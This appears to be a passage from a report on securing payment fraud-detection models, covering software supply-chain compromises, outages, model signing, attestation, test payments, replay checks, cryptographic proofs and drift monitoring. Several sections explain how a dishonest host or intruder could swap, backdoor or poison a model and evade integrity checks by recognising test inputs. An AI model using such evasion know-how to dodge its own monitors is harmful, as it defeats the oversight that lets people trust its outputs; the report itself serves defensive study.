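In the March attack, attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated steps that test and publish a new version. As JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains, the pipeline always installed the newest Trivy release without checking its hash, and so installed a malicious one. The attackers used the credentials this exposed to publish two harmful LiteLLM versions on 24 March. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the exposure as 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads, whereas LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026)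 gives it as about 40 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version automatically. Users who had specified a version in advance were unaffected.

According to Dholakia in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, LiteLLM then separated testing from publishing, stopped using long-lived credentials to publish on PyPI, and began signing its Docker images, which are ready-to-run bundles of a program and its libraries.

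Even so, attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October. Wang (2026) reports in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that a master key left in a public code repository in May had led to the theft of three access tokens for GitHub, the site that hosts LiteLLM's code. Arghire (2026) writes in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the attackers used stolen tokens to submit and approve the release. Neely (2026) adds in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that they had pointed the official pipeline at a lookalike repository. LiteLLM (2026) says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

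That version was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and the infected Docker images stayed up almost an hour longer, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. Its malicious code ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM, and collected passwords and keys for cloud services, build pipelines and databases. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, found that it could also load more code from a remote server. At the end of October, Neely wrote that nobody knew how many systems had installed that version.

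The October attack is the more worrying one for a bank. A signature check would not have caught it, because the release did come from LiteLLM's pipeline. Requiring a second person's approval might not have stopped it either, because one intruder can hold two people's tokens. An intruder who could both start a build and approve the result could tamper with a bank's fraud model in the same way.

PyTorch Lightning, a library for training neural networks, is closer to fraud modelling because a bank might run it on the machines that hold its training data. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) reports that attackers published two malicious versions on 30 April after taking over the publisher's account. The code stole developers' credentials and published further infected packages. The official advisory, OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning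 PyPi Package Versions* (2026), told users to replace all exposed credentials and rebuild affected systems, but did not give the number of victims.

The attacks continued. LiteLLM reports that on 11 May, researchers discovered malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, one of them from the AI company Mistral. In November, attackers hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building AI agents. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, reports that two malicious versions were released within roughly half an hour. These versions targeted secrets for Microsoft's cloud and for build pipelines, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*.

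The attackers in these cases were after credentials, and none of the accounts mentions an altered model. But like the break-ins at three payment processors, the attacks show that outsiders can get the kind of access needed for most entries in the table. A thief who wanted to profit from changing a fraud model would also need to understand the bank's package and have stolen cards ready to use. Selling the keys or the customer data is probably easier.

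According to press reports from October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fired an intern for interfering with the training of an AI model. It was not a fraud model, but a bank's data scientists have similar access, and checks on downloaded packages would not stop them from tampering with training.

### Failures without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The update was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Ten days later, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online.

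CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to detection rules that were written for 21 inputs, while the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the last input, so the program had never needed to read it. When a new rule required a particular value, the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. The tests had missed the problem because they also accepted any value for that input, and the automatic validator treated all 21 inputs as available. CrowdStrike classed the rules file as configuration data, not code. It has since introduced staged releases for such files.

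A fraud model could fail in much the same way. Suppose a new version adds a 21st feature, such as the number of purchases in the past hour, which the scoring servers don't yet supply. A server that rejects incomplete input would stop scoring, while one that accepts it might fill in zero for every card and continue. The stoppage is more disruptive, but operators would notice it immediately, whereas they might not notice wrong scores until the chargebacks arrived.

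On 27 January 2026, a badly formatted entry in LiteLLM's list of model prices caused the program to fall back on an older copy of the list without warning. This lasted about 20 minutes and blocked no requests, but some users lost cost tracking for newer models. A fraud-detection system that reverted to last month's exemption list without warning would also appear to work normally.

A bad fraud-detection model would not cause an outage on the scale of CrowdStrike's, because a payment company can replace the model on its own servers. CrowdStrike's software runs on millions of customers' computers, at a level where a fault can crash the whole system. But if every server receives the new model at once, a single mistake still affects every payment the company scores.

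Shop terminals are harder to repair. On 24 May 2022, Verifone H5000 terminals in Germany stopped taking cards, and the failure lasted more than a week (Benkelberg, 2022). The terminals apparently couldn't connect to the network operator, and they treated a payment as not authorised after two attempts, according to The Local (2022). Verifone put the number affected in the thousands. Hackaday's *Expired Certificate Causes German Payment Meltdown* explains that the cause was an expired security certificate stored on the device. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a certain party, and it is valid only until a set date.

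Verifone began distributing a software fix within days, but it couldn't reach every device. Unzer, a payment company, told merchants that the faulty terminals had to be repaired by hand or replaced. A spokesperson said this was a malfunction, not a security threat, according to IamExpat. The German security agency BSI (2013) had certified the H5000 with specific firmware versions in October 2013, but that did not prevent a certificate from expiring almost nine years later.

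The H5000 case did not involve a fraud model, and an expired certificate on a scoring server would be much easier to replace. A server with an expired certificate would probably reject a genuine update and keep using the old model. But if terminals ever ran fraud models themselves, recalling a bad one from older devices could take more than a week, judging by the H5000 case.

### Models a payment company trains itself

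Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine-learning models have a supply-chain problem. Developers download models from public sites and must trust the publisher's description. An attacker may have replaced the model with malware, or its makers may have used a vulnerable framework or poisoned data. Some of these risks have already led to real attacks. They propose that publishers sign their models with Sigstore, a system that records signatures in a public log. Users could then check that they have the published file, and publishers could spot signatures they had not made. Publishers could also prove which datasets they had used.

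Signing a fraud model takes negligible time. In the researchers' test on a powerful server, hashing and signing a 14-gigabyte model took 1.4 seconds, and a set of boosted trees is normally far smaller. Another possible objection to signing is that the tools are still changing too quickly.

Much of the argument concerns models made by third parties, and that part doesn't apply to a payment company that trains its own. Such a company can't be tricked into downloading a lookalike model, and it can inspect its own data and code. But its supply chain can still be attacked. In a presentation of the paper, Meiklejohn and colleagues list eight weak points, including unauthorised changes to source code, compromised libraries, a compromised build process and a compromised registry. A bank has an equivalent of nearly all of them. LiteLLM also wrote its own product, but in March attackers got in through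 a scanner that wasn't part of it.

How far the argument applies depends on what else the bank gets from outside. For a bank that trains boosted trees on its own payments, the main risks are tampered libraries, staff accounts and labels. A bank that starts from a published tabular model such as TabPFN also relies on training it did not see. A bank that buys Visa's score never receives a model file, so it has no signature to check and depends on Visa's controls.

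Signing is still useful inside a single company, because the people who train a model are often not the ones who install it. Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking the signature every time someone uses the model, not just when it is first published. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that the chipmaker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that checking the signatures at download is still a manual step. A payment company can automate that check more easily than a public model site can, because it controls both the systems that sign the model and the servers that load it.

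## Checking that the deployed model is the approved one

A server might verify a model's signature only once, when it loads the file, and then score payments with that model for weeks. In that time someone could alter the copy in the server's memory. An intruder could also have tampered with the verification program before it checked the signature. To check that the model in use is still the approved one, a bank can examine the files and the machine, or the scores the model produces.

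### Comparing hashes

Before loading a model package, the server can hash every file in it and compare the hashes with those listed for the approved release. If any hash differs, the server should refuse the package and keep the previous model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system for testing AI models in which protected hardware checks the model's hash and aborts if it is wrong.

Checking a model when it loads does not detect later changes. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the model's parameters once when it starts, reuses the result for every later answer, and relies on special hardware to protect the model after start-up. An ordinary server lacks this protection against edits in memory.

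The server can therefore repeat the check while it runs. Hashing the file again would reveal a swapped file before the next restart loads it. To find an edit in memory, the server has to write out the parameters from memory in a fixed order and hash the result, because their layout in memory differs from that in the file. At the speed that Meiklejohn and colleagues measured for a 14-gigabyte model, checking ten megabytes of trees would take about a millisecond.

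An hourly check still misses most short-lived changes. If an intruder alters the model for ten minutes at a random time and then restores it, the chance that a check runs during those ten minutes is 10/60, or 17%. At a bank that handles a million payments a day, the altered model would score about 7,000 payments before it was restored.

A more serious weakness is that the intruder may control the program that computes the hashes. He, Zhang and Lee (2018) point out in *VerIDeep* that a dishonest hosting company can use false results to convince its customers that their models are intact. The hash is useful only if it comes from a component that the intruder can't change.

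### Secure boot

Secure boot begins with a program in the device that nobody can rewrite. That program starts the next one only if its signature is valid, and the next program does the same for the operating system. A terminal with secure boot therefore starts only software signed with a trusted key, although this can include old versions with known flaws.

Measured boot records what starts without blocking anything. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a device in which the permanent program measures the boot loader, which then measures the core of the operating system before starting it. The boot loader must not be able to change the record about itself, so the permanent program signs that record or stores it where the boot loader cannot reach it.

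The chain can extend to an application. For a fraud model, it would also have to cover the model package, because operators replace models much more often than operating systems. Otherwise, a server could start up correctly and then load the wrong model.

### Attestation step by step

Attestation lets another machine check these measurements. Suppose a bank wants to check a scoring server before sending it payments. Its checking service sends the server a challenge: a random number that it uses only once, called a nonce. A protected component in the server holds a private key that ordinary programs can't read. It collects the hashes of the software and the model package and returns the signed reply

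σ = Sign(nonce, *h*<sub>software</sub>, *h*<sub>model</sub>).

The checking service verifies the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it just sent, so that the server can't reuse an old reply. It then compares both hashes with reference values from the approved release. If anything differs, the bank can stop sending payments to that server. Birkholz and colleagues give a similar example, in which a bank's system interacts with another system only if that system is known to be in a good state.

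*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware's design, how current the reference values are, and trust in the hardware maker. Outdated reference values can also cause false alarms. If a bank installs a new model on Monday but doesn't update the reference values until Tuesday, every server correctly running the new model fails the check for a day.

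The bank can identify the fraud model only from the scoring server's reply, provided the hash covers the whole model package. A terminal's reply covers its own software and perhaps its fixed rules, such as the floor limit, but not the fraud model, which runs elsewhere. A valid reply from a merchant's phone makes falsified input less likely.

### What attestation misses

Attestation checks only file integrity. A model trained on poisoned data passes because the reference hash was computed from that same model, and a server that receives outdated card histories also passes.

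Attestation can also miss changes made after the measurement. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that existing systems of this kind capture only the initial state of the protected environment. An attacker who later exploits a flaw in the software there could replace the model's parameters. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes the same limit for small devices, where attestation certifies what software is installed but not what the device then computes.

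An attacker may not need to alter a model. Chantasantitam and colleagues point to attacks on routing, the step that chooses which of several models handles a request. If someone changed the routing at a company with many models, such as Mastercard, so that one country's model scored another country's payments, every model's hash would still match the approved one.

### Test payments with known scores

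Instead of relying on a machine's report about itself, the bank can test the model's behaviour. In a known-answer test, it computes the scores of some test payments with the approved model, sends the same payments to the live server, and compares the answers. If a change alters a share *p* of decisions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen test payments reveal it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share of decisions altered | Chance that 300 tests reveal it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
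|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | about 300,000 |

A few hundred tests are enough to detect a completely different model, but not a small, targeted change.

The choice of test payments can matter more than their number. The merchant exemption described earlier lets through 40 of the 1,000 frauds in a million payments. Ignoring the false alarms it also removes, it changes 40 decisions in a million, so a bank that tests 300 random payments has only a 1.2% chance of detecting it. But the exemption changes 4% of the decisions on frauds, so the bank will almost certainly detect it by testing 300 past frauds from the same mix of merchants. The bank would still need to test legitimate payments to detect a change that makes the model decline honest customers.

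Comparing exact scores detects more changes than comparing decisions. In a boosted-tree model, each payment ends up at one endpoint, or leaf, of every tree. Suppose someone alters a leaf that 2% of payments reach, and this changes only one decision in 100,000. The 300 tests then have a 99.8% chance of detecting a changed score and a 0.3% chance of detecting a changed decision. The bank should compare decisions as well, because raising the threshold can change decisions without changing any scores.

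The bank can also choose test payments that together reach every leaf. If each tree has 32 leaves, this takes at least 32 payments, and in practice more, because the conditions for reaching different leaves can conflict. Even full coverage would not reliably expose a backdoor added as an extra branch, because payments without the trigger would get the same scores as before. If the backdoor was already in the approved model, the expected scores would include its effect, so even a test payment with the trigger would match its expected score.

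A test that supplies precomputed feature values checks only the model. To check the feature calculations too, the bank can use a test card with a known history. If the card has made three purchases in the past hour but the live score matches the one expected for no purchases, there is a fault in the feature code or the database. The bank must keep the test card's payments out of the retraining data, or the next model will learn from them.

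### Test inputs that react to small changes

A customer who can query a model only through a hosting company's interface may have to pay for each query, so researchers have looked for inputs that reveal tampering in a few attempts. He and colleagues generate them by slightly transforming ordinary inputs. To a first approximation, a small change δ in a model's parameters θ changes its output for an input *x* by

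*f*(*x*; θ + δ) − *f*(*x*; θ) ≈ ∇<sub>θ</sub>*f*(*x*; θ) · δ,

where the gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub>*f* measures how strongly the output responds to each parameter. Inputs with a large gradient therefore react to small changes. From these, He and colleagues select a set that activates as many of the network's neurons as possible, since a change to an inactive neuron could go unnoticed. They detected more than 99% of the attacks they tested on neural networks with fewer than ten queries.

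That approach works best when the customer can see detailed outputs. The method in *PublicCheck*, by Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), needs only the predicted class. It uses a generative model to create inputs close to the decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one class to another. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, explain that a slight change in a model moves this boundary a little, which can put nearby inputs on the other side. For a bank that declines payments scored above 18%, a payment scored 17.9% would be close to the boundary, while one scored 0.1% would hardly ever change sides. Wang and colleagues report detecting every attack they tried, again with fewer than ten queries.

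Fraud models are often boosted trees, which don't have the gradients that He and colleagues use. Zhao, Lao and Li (2022) adapted the idea to trees in *Integrity Authentication in Tree Models*. They search the trees for inputs on which the two most likely classes are nearly tied, then alter a few leaf values so that the model's answer changes on some of these inputs and not on others. The pattern of answers serves as a secret signature, which later tampering should change. With 20 inputs there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible signatures, so each server could have its own.

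The method worked on many public datasets with little loss of accuracy and needs no training data. But it alters the finished model, so the bank would have to approve the altered version. The search could also produce feature combinations that no real payment has, and a host might notice those.

### Why sensitive tests are easier to recognise

A dishonest host that recognises a test can answer it with the original model and use an altered one for everybody else. The promised detection in fewer than ten queries therefore depends on the tests looking like ordinary inputs. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, proved that the more the tests exceed ordinary inputs in sensitivity, the less they can resemble them.

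Let *T* be a collection of possible changes to the model. The sensitivity *s*(*x*) of an input *x* is the probability that its predicted class changes when someone applies a change drawn at random from *T*. The sensitivity gap is

Δ = (average *s* over test inputs) − (average *s* over genuine inputs).

The theorem has two parts:

TV ≥ |Δ| and BA ≥ (1 + |Δ|) / 2.

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probability that a test input falls into some set and the probability that a genuine input does. It is 0 if the two kinds of input have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. BA is the best possible balanced accuracy in telling them apart, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of test inputs and the share of genuine inputs classified correctly. Guessing gives 50%, and in general BA = (1 + TV)/2. Because sensitivity always lies between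 0 and 1, its average can't differ between test and genuine inputs by more than TV. Suppose a change to the model affects 50% of test inputs and 10% of genuine ones. The difference is 0.4, so TV is at least 0.4 and BA is at least 70%.

Hoque and colleagues measured the gap for five methods, including PublicCheck and a later version of He and colleagues' method, on three kinds of image model and three datasets. The average gaps ranged from 0.059 to 0.423, which guarantees that the tests can be recognised with a balanced accuracy of at least 53% to 71%. In practice they were much easier to recognise. The tests from the method with the smallest gap were among the easiest, so much of this probably comes from traces left by the way these methods generate inputs rather than from sensitivity itself. Better methods might leave fewer traces, but the theorem's limit would still apply to them.

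When the host knew which method the customer was using, all five methods lost their advantage. To see ten changed answers with 95% probability, a customer needed 221 ordinary images, but between 2,589 and more than 700,000 specially made ones, depending on the method. In the best case for the customer, where the host had prepared for a different method, 66 PublicCheck images were enough. New tests designed to be harder to recognise were barely more sensitive than ordinary images and needed 216 queries.

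Ordinary images did well partly because the changes in these experiments were broad, altering about 7% of the model's answers on those images. Detecting a change that affects one decision in 100,000 would take hundreds of thousands of ordinary tests, and a bank would most want sensitive tests for such changes.

### Vendor-hosted models and the bank's own servers

A bank that trains a fraud model and pays an outside company to run it is in a similar position to the customer in these experiments. The company might secretly use a compressed version to save money, a possibility that He and colleagues consider, or one of its employees might work with criminals. The bank still has the original model, so it can compute the expected answers. However, a test payment needs both plausible values and a plausible card history, and a new card with no history would probably stand out.

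A bank that buys Visa's score has no copy of the model. It could compare the scores of similar payments over time, but a routine update by Visa might look the same as tampering.

The theorem matters much less for a model on the bank's own server, because the bank can read the file, the memory and the records instead of inferring tampering from a handful of answers. If the bank does send test payments, an uncompromised server should treat them like any others. However, an intruder who controls the scoring program can do whatever a dishonest host can.

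### Replaying real payments through a trusted copy

The bank can avoid recognisable tests by checking real payments after the live server has scored them. It keeps a copy of the approved model package on a separate machine with different administrators. Each night it selects some of the day's payments at random, scores them again with this copy, and compares the results. The live server can't treat these payments differently because the bank hasn't selected them yet when the server scores them. In the theorem's terms, test inputs and genuine inputs have the same distribution, so the gap is zero.

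If the bank replays every payment, it finds every altered decision. If it replays 1%, a change that affects *k* payments goes undetected with a probability of 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>. For the exempted merchant, with 40 altered decisions in a million payments a day, the bank would have a 33% chance of detecting the change after one day and a 94% chance after a week. Full replay is probably feasible for boosted trees because they need little computing power and the second scoring doesn't have to finish within milliseconds.

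The trusted copy should recalculate the feature values from the original payment messages and from the card's history as it stood at the time of each payment, which the bank must therefore store. If it reuses the values that the live server recorded, it will repeat any error in them. The bank should compare the trusted copy's decision with the one in the reply sent to the card network, because an intruder could make the server record the correct decision but send a different one.

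Scores can differ slightly even when the deployed model is the approved one. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) notes that the floating-point arithmetic in XGBoost can give different results on different hardware or with different compilers. The bank therefore has to allow a small tolerance, perhaps one part in a million. A score change within this tolerance could alter a decision only for a payment whose score was already almost exactly at the threshold.

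*Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) proposes a live version of this check for a fraud-detection system that records its predictions on a blockchain. Several independent servers would score the same payments, and each would sign its answers and include the hash of the registered model. The signed hash is weaker protection than the comparison between servers, since a compromised server could presumably run another model and still attach the registered hash. Comparing the servers' answers would expose this unless the intruder had compromised the other servers too.

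Like the other checks, replay can't reveal a backdoor in the approved model, because the trusted copy contains it too.

### Trusted hardware

If the bank doesn't control the server, it can ask the vendor to run the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that shields programs and data even from the machine's administrators. Intel and AMD sell server processors with this feature. The approach in *Attestable Audits* would suit a vendor that wants to keep its model secret. The hardware runs an agreed test on the model and signs a statement linking the result to the model's hash. Customers can later check that the model they are using is the one that achieved that result. A bank that has never seen the model needs someone else to supply the reference value, a role *PAL*M* (2026) assigns to a trusted authority.

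Ordinary attestation does not prove that the correct code ran on unmodified inputs, for the reasons that Chantasantitam and colleagues give, although *Who Audits the Auditor?* describes such hardware as proving this. Their system, EVOLVE, is designed to provide that proof. The customer sends a request that names a model and contains the input. While the model runs, a monitor checks where the program writes in memory and which functions it calls through changeable addresses. A flag starts at 1 and drops to 0 if any of these writes or calls breaks the rules. The hardware then signs a report that covers the input, the output and the flag, so the customer can check each answer separately.

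With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for a small neural network. A tree model that needs five milliseconds would need about 5.4, a negligible increase when the whole payment has 250 milliseconds. But EVOLVE is a prototype that runs programs directly on minimal firmware, without a normal operating system, and a bank or vendor would have to rebuild its scoring software from source code to use it. It doesn't cover physical attacks or attacks that extract secrets from side effects such as timing. It will also certify a correct calculation even if the card history was already wrong when it reached the processor.

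### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the hardware. The vendor first publishes a commitment to its model, a short value that ties the vendor to that model without revealing it. With each score, the vendor can supply a proof that the committed model produced this score from this input. The bank can verify the proof without seeing the model.

The proofs are slow to produce. Arsenis, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Intelligence*, proved the results of 128 trees on 128 inputs in just under 54 seconds, about 180 times as long as the calculation without proofs. That is about 420 milliseconds per payment, more than the 250 milliseconds available for a whole payment at Ant International, and many fraud models have more than 128 trees. The bank would therefore have to approve or decline the payment before receiving the proof.

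At that rate, proofs for a million payments would take almost five days on one machine. Proofs for a random 1% would take about 70 minutes, but would have only about a 10% chance of revealing a change that affected one decision in 100,000. Proving an explanation of a decision takes longer than proving a score alone. *ExpProof* (2025) reports two to eight and a half minutes to prove one explanation of a random forest's answer, though less than half a second to verify it. Proof generation may be getting faster. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for both training and prediction that generates proofs much faster than earlier approaches.

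Proofs of training show that a model is the result of running an agreed algorithm on a committed dataset, which none of the checks on a finished file can establish. Pappas and Papadopoulos note in *Sparrow* that this takes more work than proving a prediction because it involves the whole dataset. For 100 trees, Melissaris and colleagues needed between 19 and 53 minutes over a fast local network, with 22 minutes for a dataset of about 30,000 records showing whether credit-card customers defaulted. A payment company could accept such a delay for a model that it replaces every week, but its training data may contain millions of payments, far more than these tests used.

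To make the proofs possible, Melissaris and colleagues also replaced XGBoost's usual arithmetic with a simpler kind. The simplified version's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original's, but a bank would have to compare the recall and precision of both versions before relying on the simplified one. The proof applies to whatever dataset the company committed to, even if some of its labels are false.

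A bank that has its own copy of the model doesn't need proofs of individual scores, because it can recompute them. Recomputing a score takes one ordinary calculation, whereas a proof takes about as much computation as 180. Proofs are worth considering mainly when a vendor refuses to share its model and the bank is unwilling to rely on trusted hardware.

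## Telling manipulation from ordinary change in payments

Even if a bank confirms that every server runs the approved model, that model may be poisoned. The only visible signs may then be changes in the payment data, such as shifting scores, fewer declines, or higher losses at one kind of shop, but Christmas shopping can cause all of these too.

### What a bank can watch, and how soon it warns

| Signal | Earliest useful warning | What it can miss |
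|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as amounts and shop types | Minutes to hours | Frauds that look like ordinary purchases |
| Scores | Hours | Frauds that get the same scores as ordinary purchases |
| Approval rates | Hours to a day | A few wrong approvals among many right ones |
| Reported fraud losses | Days to months | Frauds that nobody reports |

The first three signals need no labels, so they can reveal a problem long before most disputes arrive. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) describes a system from the fraud-detection company Feedzai that uses only the model's scores. It compares the last half day of scores with those from roughly the three days before, and raises an alarm when the difference is among the largest 5% so far. A burst of payments with stolen cards can trigger an alarm even if the model misses the fraud, because many additional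 low scores also change the distribution.

Monitors that don't use labels, however, cannot detect a change that affects only outcomes. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested four such monitors on 1.37 million consumer loans by damaging the data artificially. Changing the borrowers' features clearly moved the monitors' readings, but changing only which loans went bad had exactly zero effect in every period, because none of the monitors uses outcomes. The equivalent in card payments would be thieves making fuel purchases that honest customers used to make, at the same times and for the same amounts, so that only later fraud reports would differ.

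### Measuring the size of a change

The most common measure is the population stability index, which comes from credit scoring. The bank divides the scores into bands and compares each band's old share *q*<sub>*j*</sub> with its new share *p*<sub>*j*</sub>:

PSI = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*p*<sub>*j*</sub> − *q*<sub>*j*</sub>) · ln(*p*<sub>*j*</sub> / *q*<sub>*j*</sub>).

By custom, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. Suppose a new model produces these scores:

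| Score band | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low risk | 90% | 92% | 0.0004 |
| Medium risk | 8% | 7% | 0.0013 |
| High risk | 2% | 1% | 0.0069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0087 |

The index is about 0.009, far below the alarm level, although high-risk scores have halved from 20,000 to 10,000 per million payments. If payments moved only from the high band to the low one, more than 99% of the high-risk scores would have to disappear before the index reached 0.1. A fraud team that relies on the customary limit would therefore miss almost any drop in high-risk scores, the ones it cares about most.

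The index also varies by chance. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), the index fell below the limit of 0.25 in 27.5% of the simulated samples, although the simulated change was designed to give a value of about 0.25.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses cumulative shares. If *F*<sub>old</sub>(*s*) and *F*<sub>new</sub>(*s*) are the shares of payments that score at most *s*, the test measures the largest gap between them,

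*D* = max<sub>*s*</sub> |*F*<sub>new</sub>(*s*) − *F*<sub>old</sub>(*s*)|,

and asks how often chance would produce a gap that large. In the example, the gap is 0.02 after the low band and 0.01 after the medium band, so *D* is 0.02. With a million payments in each period, chance alone would produce a gap above 0.002 less than 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm.

But with that many payments, the test flags almost any change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 100,000 customers whose share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The test flags this because a change at least this large would have only a 0.15% probability of arising by chance, yet hardly anyone would call it important. One alternative the paper reviews is the largest relative change in any band, max |*p*<sub>*j*</sub> −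 *q*<sub>*j*</sub>| / *q*<sub>*j*</sub>. For the payments above, it is 50%, because of the high-risk band. The bank chooses its own limit and has to avoid very small bands, whose shares can double by chance.

Both the index and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test normally handle one feature at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy can compare whole payments. It needs a function *k* that measures how similar two payments are, and it compares the average similarity within each period with the average similarity between periods:

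MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where *x* and *x*′ are random payments from the old period, and *y* and *y*′ from the new one. Suppose half of all payments are contactless, half are under €50, and at first these are the same payments. Later, contactless and chip payments are equally likely to be under €50. Each feature on its own still splits 50/50, so a separate test of each finds nothing. If *k* is 1 when two payments match in both features and 0 otherwise, MMD² is 0.5 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25, and the change is obvious. Comparing every pair among millions of payments takes too long, so a bank would use a sample.

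### A hundred false alarms a day

A local change disappears in the bank's totals, so fraud teams also watch small segments, such as fuel purchases in one town. If a bank tests 10,000 segments every day and each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, it gets about

10,000 × 0.01 = 100

false alarms a day when nothing has changed. Staff who have to clear those every morning will probably overlook a real one.

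The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 10,000 segments and a permitted rate of 1%, a segment raises an alarm only if chance would produce its result less than once in a million times, and the probability of any false alarm that day is at most 1%. Holm's version, which Pinto and colleagues used to evaluate their system, is slightly less strict. It sorts the results from least to most likely under chance, divides the error rate by 10,000 for the first, 9,999 for the second and so on, and stops at the first result that fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient than both. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, which suits a team that can check a few dozen cases.

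All of these corrections make real changes harder to detect. For a segment that normally has 20 declines a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means the bank raises an alarm at nine or fewer. If declines halve to an average of ten, the bank has a 46% chance of noticing on the first day. With the Bonferroni correction, it raises an alarm only at two or fewer, and the chance falls to 0.3%. Testing a week's total instead of a day's raises the chance to about 97%, but the bank has to wait a week for the result.

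The bank can then sort the remaining alarms by money at risk, for example

missing declines × usual share of fraud among declines × average amount.

If 400 declines are missing at parking machines, where 5% of declined payments are frauds averaging €6, about €120 is at risk. If 20 declines are missing at electronics shops, where 29% are frauds averaging €350, about €2,000 is at risk, so the shops should come first. Adding up the amounts at risk over several weeks keeps a slow series of small thefts from staying at the bottom of the list.

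*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), by Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com, recommends grouping similar cases into one investigation. This saves time and may reveal a pattern that nobody would see in a single payment.

### Ordinary reasons for a change

The best evidence on ordinary change in shop payments comes from Belgium. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) used face-to-face card payments from March to May 2015. For every pair of days, they trained a random forest to predict which day a payment came from. If it did better than guessing, the payments on the two days differed.

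The 92 days fell into four groups that matched the calendar almost perfectly: working days, Saturdays and most Fridays, Sundays and public holidays, and weekdays in the school holidays. A monitor that compares Sunday with Saturday will therefore raise an alarm every week. The bank should compare each Sunday with earlier Sundays, and Easter with the previous Easter.

Payments also change over longer periods. *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (2023) found that both legitimate and fraudulent online card payments at a French bank changed between 2018 and the end of 2021. In Solozobov's loan data, natural change alone eventually pushed the combined alarm score to its maximum. The individual measures still distinguished artificial damage from natural change, but only by comparison with an undamaged copy of the same data, which a bank doesn't have.

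New merchants bring new kinds of purchases, and thieves invent new methods without trying to influence the model's training. The bank causes drift too. The largest jump in one of Pinto and colleagues' datasets came from the release of a new model. A poisoned or tampered model also arrives with a release, so the timing of a jump isn't enough to tell manipulation from an ordinary update.

Even specialists find such alarms hard to interpret. Pinto and colleagues showed data scientists 100 reports, about half from real alarms and half from quiet periods. The data scientists were more confident that an alarm was genuine when the report came from a real one, but overall they did not see a significantly clearer pattern in those reports.

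### When someone causes the drift

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes valid drift, a real change that the model should learn, from adversarial drift, which an attacker creates with false data. Adversarial drift can make a model adapt to a false change or keep it from adapting to a real one. The attacker may add scattered false records or a group of them that looks like a new pattern.

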